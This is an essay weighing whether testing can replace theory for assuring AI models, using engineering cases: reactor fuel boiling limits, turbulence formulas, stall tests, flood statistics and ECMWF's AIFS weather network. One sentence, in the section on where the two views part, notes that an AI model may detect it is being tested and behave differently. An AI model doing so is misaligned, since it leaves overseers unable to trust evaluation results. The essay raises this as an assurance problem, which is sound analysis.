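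Early flying also killed people. Otto Lilienthal, a German gliding pioneer, died after a crash in 1896, and Thomas Selfridge, a US Army lieutenant, died in 1908 as a passenger in an aeroplane that Orville Wright was flying. The Wright brothers had no adequate theory of lift, but in 1901 they built a small wind tunnel, measured the forces on scores of miniature wings, and designed their aircraft from the resulting tables rather than building aeroplanes until one flew. LeCun is right that the aeroplane came before the theory, but the Wrights had empirical correlations to work from. A critic quoted by VentureBeat makes a similar objection to LeCun's comparison, that this kind of engineering historically built on natural science.

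Secret codes are a worse precedent for LeCun. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the exchange, compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. The Vigenère cipher, for instance, was reputed to be unbreakable for about three centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for breaking it in 1863. Many messages may have stayed secret before then, but none of them tested the cipher against an opponent who knew his method. AI models also have opponents, since some users work hard to make them misbehave.

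Rahimi had not asked for theory to come first. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical methods are important and denied that the problem was one of theory. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let researchers share what they had learned. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explain that by rigour they mainly mean better experiments. They want researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, and stop treating a high benchmark score as an explanation.

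Rahimi and Recht point out that when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order, it rounds them slightly differently, and this alone can lead training to a very different result. They also note that a faster training method can produce a network that does worse on new data, because practitioners have adjusted their designs to suit the usual method. Engineers who change one component therefore cannot assume that their earlier test results still apply. On Rahimi and Recht's account, testing might replace theory, but only if the tests isolate causes well enough to predict the effects of a change.

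### Where the two views part

The case for relying on testing is in some ways stronger for a frontier model than for a drug, because a developer can copy a model exactly, run it millions of times, and withdraw it within hours. If a random sample of three million conversations contained no serious failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a million, a far tighter bound than a drug trial can give. Theory doesn't offer certainty either. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used software to check every possible state of the design of a computer that helped guide the landing. They could rule out errors in the design, but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing.

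Whether these advantages are enough depends partly on what people in the older fields know. Scherer and LeCun stress how little people understood about the things they used, while Stanovsky and colleagues reply that regulation has always relied on the best causal theory available. Jenner's milkmaids and the Wrights' tables suggest that people may know reliable regularities long before they can derive them. If the same is true of turbulence and chaotic weather, they are cases where the derivation is missing, and they do not show that engineers can manage without regularities.

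The two sides also disagree about whether provoking failures can replace predicting them. Boiler inspectors could rely on provoking failures because pressure gave them a scale from mild to severe. People who attack a model with hostile prompts find failures, but it is unclear what a model's surviving those attacks implies about how it will handle other requests.

A test sample may not represent later use. Human biology changes slowly, but developers update AI models and users find new uses for them. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, as in the pneumonia case.

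Any test will miss some failures, so it matters who they harm and how badly. Early aviators mostly risked their own lives, a few at a time, whereas passengers on the steamboat *Sultana* had no say in the state of the boilers that exploded and killed many of them in a single night. Testing is easier to accept as a substitute for theory when the failures it misses are small and visible, and when someone can stop the harm before it spreads.

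Finally, even if testing can sometimes stand in for theory, as with drugs and boilers, the conditions that allow this may not hold for AI models. An inspector's presence doesn't change the pressure at which a boiler bursts, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

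## Turbulence: missing regularities, or regularities nobody has derived?

An engineer choosing a pump for a water main can't predict the path of any particular eddy in the pipe. But she needs only the average pressure loss, which a one-line formula gives to within about 10%. Whether turbulence supports the case for assuring systems without theory depends on where such formulas come from and what engineers do where the formulas fail.

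### Known equations, too many eddies

Fluids obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of fluid and date from the first half of the nineteenth century. The equations are difficult to apply to turbulence because its eddies range so widely in size. In a pipe 10 centimetres wide that carries water at 2 metres per second, the largest eddies are nearly as wide as the pipe. They break up into smaller and smaller eddies until viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, smooths away the smallest, which are about 0.03 millimetres across.

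To follow them all, a computer would have to divide the water into cells of about that size, nearly 300 billion for each metre of pipe. It would also have to recalculate the flow about every 15 microseconds, the time the water takes to cross one cell. On the usual estimate, doubling the water's speed multiplies the computation by eight. Supercomputers have done such calculations for short lengths of smooth pipe, but they are far from being able to do them for the air around a whole airliner.

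Engineers mostly want averages, so they could try averaging the equations first. Write the speed along the pipe as u = U + u′, where U is the average and u′ the fluctuation around it, and the speed towards the wall as v = V + v′. The equations contain the product uv, because moving water carries its momentum along with it. Since the fluctuations average to zero, most of the cross terms drop out, which leaves

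average of uv = UV + average of u′v′.

The last term is not zero. Suppose half the time the water moves towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second and runs 0.2 metres per second faster than average along the pipe, and the other half it moves away at 0.1 and runs 0.2 slower. Each fluctuation averages to zero, but their product is 0.02 in both cases. Eddies carry momentum to the wall in this way, which accounts for most of the friction.

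So the averaged equations contain a new unknown. The Navier–Stokes equations yield an equation for it, but that equation contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, and the equation for those contains averages of four. Continuing this way always leaves more unknowns than equations, which is known as the closure problem. Engineers work around it by adding an assumption, usually that eddies act like extra viscosity, and fitting its constants to experiments.

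### The pipe formula

Some of the regularity in turbulent flow comes from theory. If we measure lengths in pipe diameters and speeds as multiples of the average speed, the fluid's properties enter the equations only through the Reynolds number, Re = vD/ν. Here v is the average speed, D is the diameter and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. Two smooth pipes with the same Reynolds number therefore have the same flow statistics in these units, even if one carries water at 2 metres per second and the other carries air at 30. For a rough pipe, engineers add a second number, ε/D, which is the height of the bumps divided by the diameter.

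From this argument engineers know that friction depends on two numbers, but not how it depends on them. In the 1930s Johann Nikuradse glued sand grains inside pipes and measured the friction. Cyril Colebrook used results like these in a formula that he published in 1939:

1/√f = −2 log10(ε/(3.7D) + 2.51/(Re√f)).

Here f is the friction factor, which is used to calculate the pressure loss. A theoretical argument about how the flow's speed changes near a wall partly justifies the logarithm, but the constants 3.7 and 2.51 come from measurements.

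For the water pipe, ν is 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, so Re is 200,000. New steel has bumps of about 0.045 millimetres. Because f appears on both sides, one starts with a guess. A guess of 0.02 on the right gives 0.0185 on the left, and putting 0.0185 back in gives 0.0186, where it settles. Over 100 metres of pipe, with ρ the density of water, the pressure loss is

f × (length/D) × ρv²/2 = 0.0186 × 1,000 × 2,000 ≈ 37,000 pascals,

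or 37 kilopascals, a little over a third of atmospheric pressure.

Suppose the true friction may be 10% higher than the formula predicts. The engineer then buys a pump that can supply 41 kilopascals at this flow, plus the pressure needed to lift the water uphill. The extra 4 kilopascals requires about 60 watts of pumping power. If she left out the margin and friction was 10% higher, the pump would deliver about 5% less water. A small error in the formula leads to a small shortfall, so a small margin is enough.

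Rust is a bigger threat. If it makes the bumps grow to half a millimetre, f rises to 0.031 and the loss to about 62 kilopascals, far outside a 10% margin. The formula still holds for the rusted pipe, and the engineer can allow for the rust because roughness is one of the formula's inputs.

Derived laws also have limits. Below a Reynolds number of about 2,000, the flow in a pipe is smooth, and theory alone gives f = 64/Re. At a Reynolds number of 200,000, this law gives a pressure loss of 0.6 kilopascals, which is 58 times too low. The derivation is still correct, because smooth flow remains a solution of the equations at that speed, but small disturbances break it up in an ordinary pipe. In 1883, Osborne Reynolds found the approximate Reynolds number at which this happens by injecting dye into water in glass tubes.

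### How close reactor fuel may come to the boiling limit

The formulas for critical heat flux, the point at which boiling stops cooling reactor fuel properly, are a harder case because the change is sudden and theory contributes less. *DCHF-1 Correlation for Predicting Critical Heat Flux* (Mitry, 1989), a report for the American utility Duke Power, stated that no satisfactory theory existed for bundles of fuel rods. Thirty years later, Kaizer and colleagues could still report only a belief that bubbles crowd together and keep water off the metal. They attribute the difficulty partly to turbulence and the many length scales involved. A literature review by EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, concluded that engineers could not justify applying standard turbulence models to fuel rod bundles.

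American guidance for pressurised-water reactors nevertheless sets a target of 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod avoids the transition in normal operation and in disturbances that operators should expect. Engineers call this the 95/95 criterion and can turn it into a limit on the ratio of predicted critical heat flux to actual heat flux.

For each laboratory test, engineers divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. A ratio below 1 means the formula was too optimistic. If the ratios follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, 95% of them lie above m − 1.645s. But engineers have to estimate m and s from a limited number of tests, and a lucky set of tests can make a formula look better than it is. So they replace 1.645 with a larger number k from published tables. It is chosen so that, in 95% of possible test series, at least 95% of all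 future ratios would lie above m − ks, with m and s estimated from that series.

With 95% confidence, then, the true critical heat flux is at least (m − ks) times the prediction in 95% of cases. The fuel meets the criterion if the actual heat flux stays below that:

actual ≤ (m − ks) × predicted.

Dividing both sides gives

predicted/actual ≥ 1/(m − ks).

The limit depends on the number of tests as well as on the scatter. For m = 1 and s = 0.085:

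| Independent tests | k | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 1.33 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.93 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 1.17 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 1.16 |

Increasing the number of tests from ten to a thousand removes about half of the margin. Further tests remove hardly any more, because the rest comes from the scatter, which only a better formula can reduce. If a new formula halved the scatter, the limit after a thousand tests would drop from 1.17 to 1.08. Fuel could then give off up to 93% of the predicted critical heat flux, instead of 85%. Without the theory needed for such a formula, operators are not allowed to produce that extra power.

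Engineers don't need to assume that results follow a bell curve. If they run 59 independent tests, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 5% of future results will fall below the lowest test result.

### A thousand measurements and a handful of designs

For years the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse used a formula called W-3, with a limit of about 1.3. *New Westinghouse Correlation WRB-1 for Predicting Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Motley, Hill and colleagues, 1984) describes its replacement, which the company had first submitted in 1976. The paper uses 1,147 measurements from 24 series of tests on electrically heated bundles of 9 to 25 rods. The ratio of measured to predicted values had a mean of 1.0043 and a standard deviation of 0.0873, and the paper proposes a limit of 1.17 based on these figures. Where both formulas predict the same critical heat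 flux, lowering the limit from 1.30 to 1.17 lets the fuel give off 11% more heat.

The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the calculation in a 1978 evaluation, which Motley and colleagues reprint. A limit of 1.17 assumes that only about 5% of measurements fall below 0.855 times the prediction. In one series of 36 measurements, labelled A-20, six fell that low, when only one or two should have. The highest was 0.94 times the prediction, although about half should have been above the prediction. The staff wrote that for that bundle the overall mean and standard deviation had "little or no meaning".

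The staff then compared the series with one another and found that in most comparisons they differed by far more than chance would explain. Changing the shape of the bundle shifted the results in a way that the formula missed. So the staff split the scatter into two parts, within a series (s_W) and between series (s_A), and combined them:

s = √(s_W² + s_A²).

They did this separately for two designs of grid, the metal lattice that holds the rods apart and stirs the water. For the "R" grid the parts were 0.082 and 0.030, which combine to 0.087, and the limit stayed at 1.17. For the "L" grid they were 0.065 and 0.072, which combine to 0.097. Westinghouse had tested only five bundles with L grids, and the staff calculated that the data were worth about as much as 14 independent measurements. That makes k about 2.6. With a mean of 0.982, the limit comes to

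1/(0.982 − 2.61 × 0.097) ≈ 1.37,

which is higher than the old formula's. The staff told Westinghouse that it could lower the figure by testing more or by improving the formula.

More measurements on the same five bundles would have helped very little, because the next fuel design would be a different bundle. Drug trials have the same problem when all the patients come from a few families.

Motley and colleagues' formula also contained terms that the staff could not explain, such as the length of the heated rods. A formula that used the true local conditions of the water should not have needed that length. The staff accepted the term because it improved the fit. But they reasoned that a formula that misrepresents the physics may fail in bundles unlike the tested ones, so they allowed the formula only for designs whose rod size, rod spacing, heated length, vane design and grid spacing all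 fell within the tested range.

None of the 24 bundles exactly matched real reactor fuel. For instance, electric current can bend heater rods by magnetism, so the testers had added small support grids that reactor fuel doesn't have. Those grids might have stirred the water and made the results too good. The staff had no direct data on this, but other experiments showed that the stirring from such grids dies out within 8 to 10 inches. In the tests most like real fuel, the boiling changed at least 10 inches past the grids, so the staff added no penalty. They didn't need new tests because they understood how the grids affected the water.

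### A safety case that gives physics no credit

Reviewers have since turned this experience into a general method. Kaizer and colleagues divide the claim that a boiling formula can be trusted into three smaller claims: that the experimental data are appropriate, that the formula is logical, and that its validation is sufficient. They keep dividing until each claim is small enough to support with evidence, and they rank the evidence from weak to strong.

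Reviewers do not assume that a formula can predict anything beyond what validation has shown, even if engineers derived it partly from physics. According to Kaizer and colleagues, a formula would be acceptable even if engineers had guessed its coefficients, as long as they had measured its uncertainty. This is a strong precedent for the view that testing can replace theory.

Measuring the uncertainty is the difficult part. A formula will look too accurate if engineers check it against the same data they used to fit it, so reviewers usually expect them to hold back 20 or 30% of the data. Engineers also have to look for groups of tests in which the formula does worse. Mitry fitted a new formula to 1,004 published measurements on Westinghouse bundles and derived a single limit of 1.194. He saw no bias for any variable, but his own breakdown gives a mean of 0.974 for the 356 measurements with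 grids 22 inches apart. Those measurements alone would require a limit of about 1.25. Under Kaizer and colleagues' guidance, when groups of data differ, engineers should take the limit from the worst group. Recent reviews using a newer search method have found several regions where formulas were too optimistic, and these needed more analysis or testing.

A boiling formula may have six or more inputs, and engineers usually define its range by setting a minimum and a maximum for each. With six inputs, those limits form a six-dimensional box, and many of its corners contain no data. For example, if all the low-pressure tests used slow flows, nobody has tested low pressure with fast flow, even though each is within its own range. Reactors use only part of the box, a region one engineer described as a "hyper-jelly bean". Reviewers mostly check the inputs two at a time, which takes 15 plots for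 six inputs. Kaizer and colleagues know of no method that checks all the inputs at once, and no exact rule for how much data is enough. Reviewers judge by comparison with formulas they have already approved.

Sometimes analysts have to use a formula outside its tested range anyway. In *Quantification of Uncertainties Associated With Using 28-Element BLA CHF Correlation*, Hasanein, Parlatan and colleagues sought to justify doing this with a formula for critical heat flux. They had no tests of the formula in those conditions and needed something else to represent the physics, so they turned to a look-up table of critical heat flux and a model of how the film of water on a rod dries out.

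The 95/95 criterion is also fairly lenient. A rod at the limit could have up to a 5% chance of reaching the transition. Regulators can tolerate that partly because reaching the transition does not always damage the fuel, and because the reactor vessel and the containment building stand between damaged fuel and the public. Reducing the chance to one in a million using the formula alone would require a limit of about 1.7, if the formula's errors followed a bell curve. But a thousand tests can't show that the curve holds for such rare errors, and rare extremes often don't follow it.

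### Stall

Aircraft designers meet the limits of turbulence models when a wing is close to stalling. As a wing tilts further up into the oncoming air, its lift increases until the air separates from the upper surface, and then the lift falls. Designers need to know the maximum lift because it determines how slowly an aircraft can land and how much it can carry. They usually calculate the flow from the averaged equations, which they close with a fitted turbulence model.

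This works well while the air follows the wing. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics runs workshops that compare such calculations for wings with their flaps out. *Numerical Simulation of Three-dimensional High-Lift Configurations Using Data-Driven Turbulence Model* (2025) reports that the workshops concluded that the usual methods still fail to predict the forces on a wing near stall. They also mispredict the effect of moving the flaps when the wing is at a gentler angle. Both situations involve large regions of separated air.

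In *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM*, Zauner, Sansica and colleagues (2024) ran calculations at Japan's space agency on NASA's standard test shape. Near stall, their results depended heavily on the choice of turbulence model and on the flow pattern from which the computer started. Even with finer grids, the standard methods produced the wrong kind of flow near maximum lift. When several reasonable models give different answers, designers can at least tell that they have left the region where they can rely on any of them.

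Zauner and colleagues recommend computing the larger eddies directly near stall and modelling only the rest, which took them ten times as much computation. This doesn't always work either. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) combined a simulation of the large eddies with a machine-learned model of the air next to the surface, and tested it on the NASA shape at angles of 6, 17.7 and 23.5 degrees. Near and beyond stall, both the learned model and a conventional one differed significantly from the reference data.

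*Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026) had more success with a simpler shape, a wing section with a single flap. A widely used turbulence model predicted that the section would stall at too low an angle. A learned correction adds eddy viscosity where neighbouring layers of air move at very different speeds, and with it the model accurately matched the stall angle and maximum lift. The result is encouraging, but the correction is another fitted regularity, and a wing section with one flap is much simpler than a complete aircraft with engines and a fuselage.

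Wind tunnels are of limited help because most cannot match the Reynolds number of a full-size airliner. A one-tenth scale model in ordinary air would need an airflow of 700 metres per second to match an airliner landing at 70 metres per second. That is about twice the speed of sound, and air behaves quite differently at that speed. A few special tunnels reach the right Reynolds number by using cold, compressed nitrogen.

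So test pilots still stall real aircraft. American rules require them to demonstrate stalls in straight flight and in banked turns, and to measure the stall speed while slowing by no more than one knot per second. The approach speed for landing must be at least 1.23 times the measured stall speed. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the wing uses about two-thirds of its maximum lift at that minimum approach speed. If designers relied on a calculation that overstated the maximum lift, and the true value were 10% lower, the aircraft would stall at a speed about 5% higher than calculated, and the margin would shrink from 23% to 17%. A flight test removes most of that error for the aircraft type tested, and nobody has to explain why the air separated when it did.

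### What each view can take from this

Advocates of testing are right that engineers don't have to derive the numbers they use. Colebrook's constants came from experiments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviewers don't count a boiling formula's physical basis in its favor, and pilots measure stall speeds that designers cannot calculate reliably. In each case engineers measured either the quantity itself or the error in a formula for it, then left a suitable safety margin.

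These engineers do have regularities, and they have derived some of them. Nobody can solve the equations of fluid flow for a whole aircraft, but the same equations show that a pipe's friction depends on the Reynolds number and the roughness, so an experiment with air can help an engineer who pumps water. For boiling, theory contributes less and engineers stay much closer to the conditions they have tested. I think the most useful lesson of this case is that engineers extrapolate less from test results when they have less theory.

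The reviewers caught the problem with series A-20 because they could sort the tests by the shape of the bundle. Someone who averages an AI model's results over a million conversations also needs to know how many kinds of conversation the million contains, but has no equivalent of the bundle's shape to sort them by. If there are a few dozen kinds, the million conversations may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen tests about how the model will handle a new kind.

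## Chaotic systems: what can be promised when the future state cannot be forecast

An engineer sizing a pump can average the eddies away. A weather forecaster can't, because storms are large eddies and people want to know where each one will go. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed why such forecasts fail after a while, even for a system with no randomness in it. He reduced the motion of a fluid heated from below to three equations and had a computer solve them step by step. The simulated fluid turned one way for a time, then the other, and switched at irregular intervals. Yet the height of each peak in one of the variables almost exactly determined the height of the next. Lorenz idealised this relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1:

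next = 2 × current, if current is below ½

next = 2 − 2 × current, if current is above ½.

Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and keeps alternating between those two values. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, which is close to the first sequence. But the gap doubles at every step, and after nine steps the first sequence is at 0.4 and the second is at 0.912.

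Lorenz remarked that someone who had never seen the equations could have forecast the next peaks from a plot of earlier ones, so short forecasts didn't require theory. He concluded that long forecasts were impossible by any method unless the forecaster knew the present state exactly. He could not tell from his results whether the limit for the real atmosphere was a few days or a few centuries.

### How fast errors grow

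Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 1% of the largest possible error, and the error doubles every two days. It fills the whole range after t days, where

1% × 2^(t/2) = 100%, so t = 2 × log₂ 100 ≈ 13.3 days.

With instruments ten times as accurate, the error would start at 0.1% and take 2 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 19.9 days to reach 100%. This is a gain of 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement would add only 6.6 more.

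Real forecast errors grow more slowly as they approach their ceiling. In *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, Buizza (2010) fitted a curve that includes this slowdown to forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The error in a standard measure of pressure patterns over the northern hemisphere reached 95% of its ceiling after 15.2 days.

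Buizza also recounts how estimates of the doubling time fell. Researchers put it at five days in 1966, and Lorenz put it at 1.85 days in 1982. By the winter of 2000–01 it was between 1.1 and 1.4 days for the start of a forecast. The estimates fell because earlier models were too sluggish, so errors grew more slowly in them than in a realistic atmosphere.

The sum above may even be too optimistic, because very small errors grow faster than larger ones. Suppose the first halving of the initial error adds a day to the forecast, the next adds half a day, the next a quarter, and so on. Then even perfect instruments would add only two days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it sets a limit on atmospheric forecasts that no finite improvement in measurement can overcome.

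Not everyone accepts the two-week limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful forecasts of past weather out to at least 33 days, made after adjusting the starting conditions. But the adjustment used knowledge of the weather that followed, which a real forecaster would not have. The result suggests that good enough starting conditions may exist, but doesn't show how to find them in time.

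### Promising a probability

Forecasters can still say how likely each outcome is. For more than thirty years ECMWF has run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same period from slightly different starting states. If it rains in Oslo on Thursday in 15 of 50 forecasts, the chance of rain is 30%. ECMWF's *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts* explains that the forecasts may stay close together or soon scatter, depending on the state of the atmosphere at the start, so an ensemble also shows which days are hard to forecast.

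Meteorologists test their forecasts of a 30% chance of rain by collecting all the occasions on which they made one and counting how often it rained, because a single day cannot prove such a forecast wrong. If it rained about 30% of the time, and their forecasts of 10% and 90% also match how often it rained, the ensemble is calibrated. Even with a calibrated ensemble, the count varies by chance. Out of 100 independent forecasts of 30%, anything from 21 to 39 rainy days would be unsurprising. For 1,000 forecasts, the range is proportionally narrower, at roughly 270 to 330.

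A forecaster can be calibrated and still useless. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. A better forecaster might forecast 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and also be calibrated, with rain on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters, with lower scores being better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. The first forecaster scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the second scores 0.09.

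Even the best ensembles are imperfectly calibrated. A committee of ECMWF's member states noted that its ensemble forecasts of tropical cyclone positions had gone from too little spread to too much. This was detectable because cyclones occur every year. Forecasts that give an event a one-in-a-thousand chance are far harder to check, because seeing ten such events would take about 10,000 forecasts, or 27 years of making one a day.

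Forecasters can also predict averages further ahead than the weather on particular days. ECMWF has issued monthly forecasts since 2004 and seasonal ones since 1997, although it judged its seasonal skill in 2025 to be modest.

### Floods that nobody has recorded

A dam outlasts every forecast. Its designer doesn't need to know when the floods will come, only how high they are likely to get in the dam's lifetime. Engineers describe this with return periods. The 100-year flood is the level that the water has a one in 100 chance of exceeding in any given year, and the T-year flood is the level with a chance of 1/T. If one year's flood doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is

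1 − (1 − 1/T)^n.

For a 100-year flood over 50 years this is 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395, or about 39%, so a house built to withstand nothing larger is at high risk. For a 10,000-year flood it is 1 − 0.9999^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%. But if a country has a hundred sites that each face this 0.5% risk, and their floods are independent, the chance that at least one site floods in 50 years is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39% again.

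The formula is simple, but somebody has to work out how high the 10,000-year flood is, usually from a century of records or less. A hundred years of records have only a 1% chance of containing such a flood, and a 37% chance of not containing even a 100-year one. So the engineer fits a curve to the highest level of each year and extends it. Suppose the records put the 10-year flood at 4 metres and the 100-year flood at 5. The next tenfold step in rarity might add another metre, or somewhat more or less:

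| Each tenfold step adds | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood | 10,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% less than the last | 5.0 m | 5.8 m | 6.4 m |
| The same as the last | 5.0 m | 6.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 26% more than the last | 5.0 m | 6.3 m | 7.8 m |

These curves agree for the recorded floods but differ by 1.4 metres for the flood that matters for the dam. A hundred yearly maxima are often too few to choose among them.

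A theorem narrows the choice of curve. Just as averages of many measurements tend towards a bell curve, the maxima of long series tend, under fairly broad conditions, towards a single family of curves, which includes all the rows of the table. But the shape of the curve still has to be estimated from the data, and the theorem only covers maxima of one kind of process. If melting snow caused every flood in the records but the 10,000-year flood would come from a hurricane, the records contain no information about that flood, however well the curve fits them.

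The tsunami that flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011 was outside the designers' experience. In the 1960s they based the plant's defences on a tsunami that an earthquake in Chile had sent across the Pacific in 1960, and engineers later revised the design height upwards. The 2011 tsunami was more than twice the revised height, so a margin meant to cover ordinary measurement errors would have made no difference. The flooding disabled the backup generators, and fuel melted in three reactors.

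Some evidence existed outside the modern records. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland on the coast to the north. In 2008 a calculation for the plant's operator produced a wave well above the design height, but the operator did not raise the defences before 2011. An engineer would have learned more from knowing where the sand came from and how the sea floor could slip than from another few decades of tide-gauge readings.

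Even a long and well-fitted record helps only if the future resembles it. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) point out that engineers throughout the developed world have designed water systems on this assumption, called stationarity, and argue that climate change has made it invalid. At the time, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades. Milly and colleagues criticize planners only for being slow to change their methods, not for ignoring climate change.

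If the yearly chance of exceeding today's 100-year flood rises steadily from 1% to 3% over 50 years, the chance of at least one such flood in that time is 64%, compared with 39% if the yearly chance stays at 1%. Longer records don't help, since the extra years describe a climate that no longer exists. Physics gives some reason to expect heavier downpours before anyone has recorded them, because air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. How much a particular river will rise is much less certain.

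### A neural network that forecasts the weather

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the weather every day, whereas engineers have to extend flood curves because they can't wait for the floods. This daily checking has let forecasters accept a kind of AI on its record. ECMWF (2025) reports that it put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network, into operation alongside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025, and that a version that produces an ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July.

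*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned from data for 1979 to 2022 to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state and its state six hours earlier. The network was not given the equations of fluid flow. For longer forecasts, its output becomes its next input. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

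ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has 5 to 15% lower errors than the physical model for most variables, out to 15 days. AIFS can forecast rain up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. It also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better, but tends to underestimate their strength.

These scores don't show that such networks have learned the right physics, and in one respect they have not. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained a similar network to run backwards and work out earlier weather from today's. Its backward predictions stayed skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a forward version. Physical equations can't do this in practice, because running them backwards turns friction into its opposite, so small errors grow rapidly and the calculation breaks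 down. The networks also lacked the real butterfly effect, since tiny errors did not grow especially fast in them.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They argue that the networks learn how those motions usually affect the large-scale weather, without inheriting the errors that the motions would introduce into a simulation. They tested this on Pangu-Weather, a family of networks that step forward by different amounts of time. The network with 24-hour steps made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days, although its errors grew much more like those in a physical model. The one-hour network also had to take 24 times as many steps, which gave its mistakes more chances to build up. But in a simple artificial system, adding the small, fast variables to the training data also made forecasts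 worse.

This supports the view that testing can substitute for theory, at least for ordinary weather. A regulator who insisted on physical realism would have preferred the worse forecast. However, a network that is accurate for unphysical reasons can make errors that a physicist would not think to check for. The version of AIFS before February 2025 often predicted negative rainfall. It could also predict more rain from convection (the rising of warm air) than in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both errors by building the constraints into the network, which now replaces negative rainfall with zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total.

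A worse fault appeared after AIFS went into operation. The network starts each forecast from ECMWF's analysis, a best estimate of the current atmosphere that combines observations with a short forecast by the physical model. When engineers upgraded the physical model, the soil moisture in the analysis changed, and AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any weather system. The developers called this "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) explains that the network had learned an unphysical relationship between soil moisture and rainfall. Rain makes soil wet, but the network was also using wet soil to predict rain, much as the hospital network used asthma to predict lower risk.

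Engineers quickly corrected the soil data, retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture, and released a new version on 27 August 2025. The next large upgrade of the physical model arrived in May 2026, and this time they prepared for it. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways they tried to retrain AIFS for the changed inputs.

### Storms stronger than any in training

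Cyclones cover very little of the globe at any time, so an AI model can forecast them badly and still have an excellent average score. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared three AI models with ECMWF's physical ensemble on 178 cyclones. The best of the three, FGN, predicted the storm's position better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But FGN and a second model, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds, and their ensembles were poorly calibrated. In the earlier seasons, GenCast scored better overall around cyclones than the third model, but it underestimated peak winds by more for the first six days or so.

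The bias comes partly from the training data. The networks learned mainly from a reconstruction of past weather in which cyclone winds are already too weak, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that further training on better data had not removed the bias. Other training data may help more. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained partly on a worldwide database of past cyclones, and its developers claim that it gives a day or more of extra warning on track, intensity and size. They make this claim in their abstract, which Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* reprints.

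None of this shows how the networks would handle a storm stronger than any in their training data. In 2025 Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by removing all cyclones of category 3 and above from a network's training data and then having it forecast category 5 storms. Its ordinary forecasts were still good, but it greatly underestimated the strength of the category 5 storms. When they removed the strong cyclones from one ocean only, the network had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because its training data included similar storms from elsewhere. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) cites this test and another in which physical models beat AI models at forecasting record-breaking extremes.

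The same network could therefore generalize from one ocean to another, but not from weak storms to strong ones. Its average score could not have shown this. We have more reason to expect a physical model to work in an unprecedented storm, because the equations of fluid flow don't change when the wind gets stronger. But it still relies on fitted formulas for clouds and turbulence, so it isn't guaranteed to work.

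### Why forecasters could accept it

AIFS had a long trial before anyone had to depend on it. From October 2023 it produced four global forecasts a day, which ECMWF published, making about 2,000 by February 2025. Consecutive forecasts share much of the same weather, so these were fewer than 2,000 independent tests, but they covered more than a full year of seasons. Each forecast could be compared with the actual weather within days.

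ECMWF publishes its scores on its website and presents them each year to a committee of its member states, which can compare them with their own experience. The committee welcomed the information on how AIFS behaves because it helps users decide how far to trust it. The scores show that AIFS makes cyclones too weak, so a forecaster whose area is in a cyclone's path knows to check the physical model as well.

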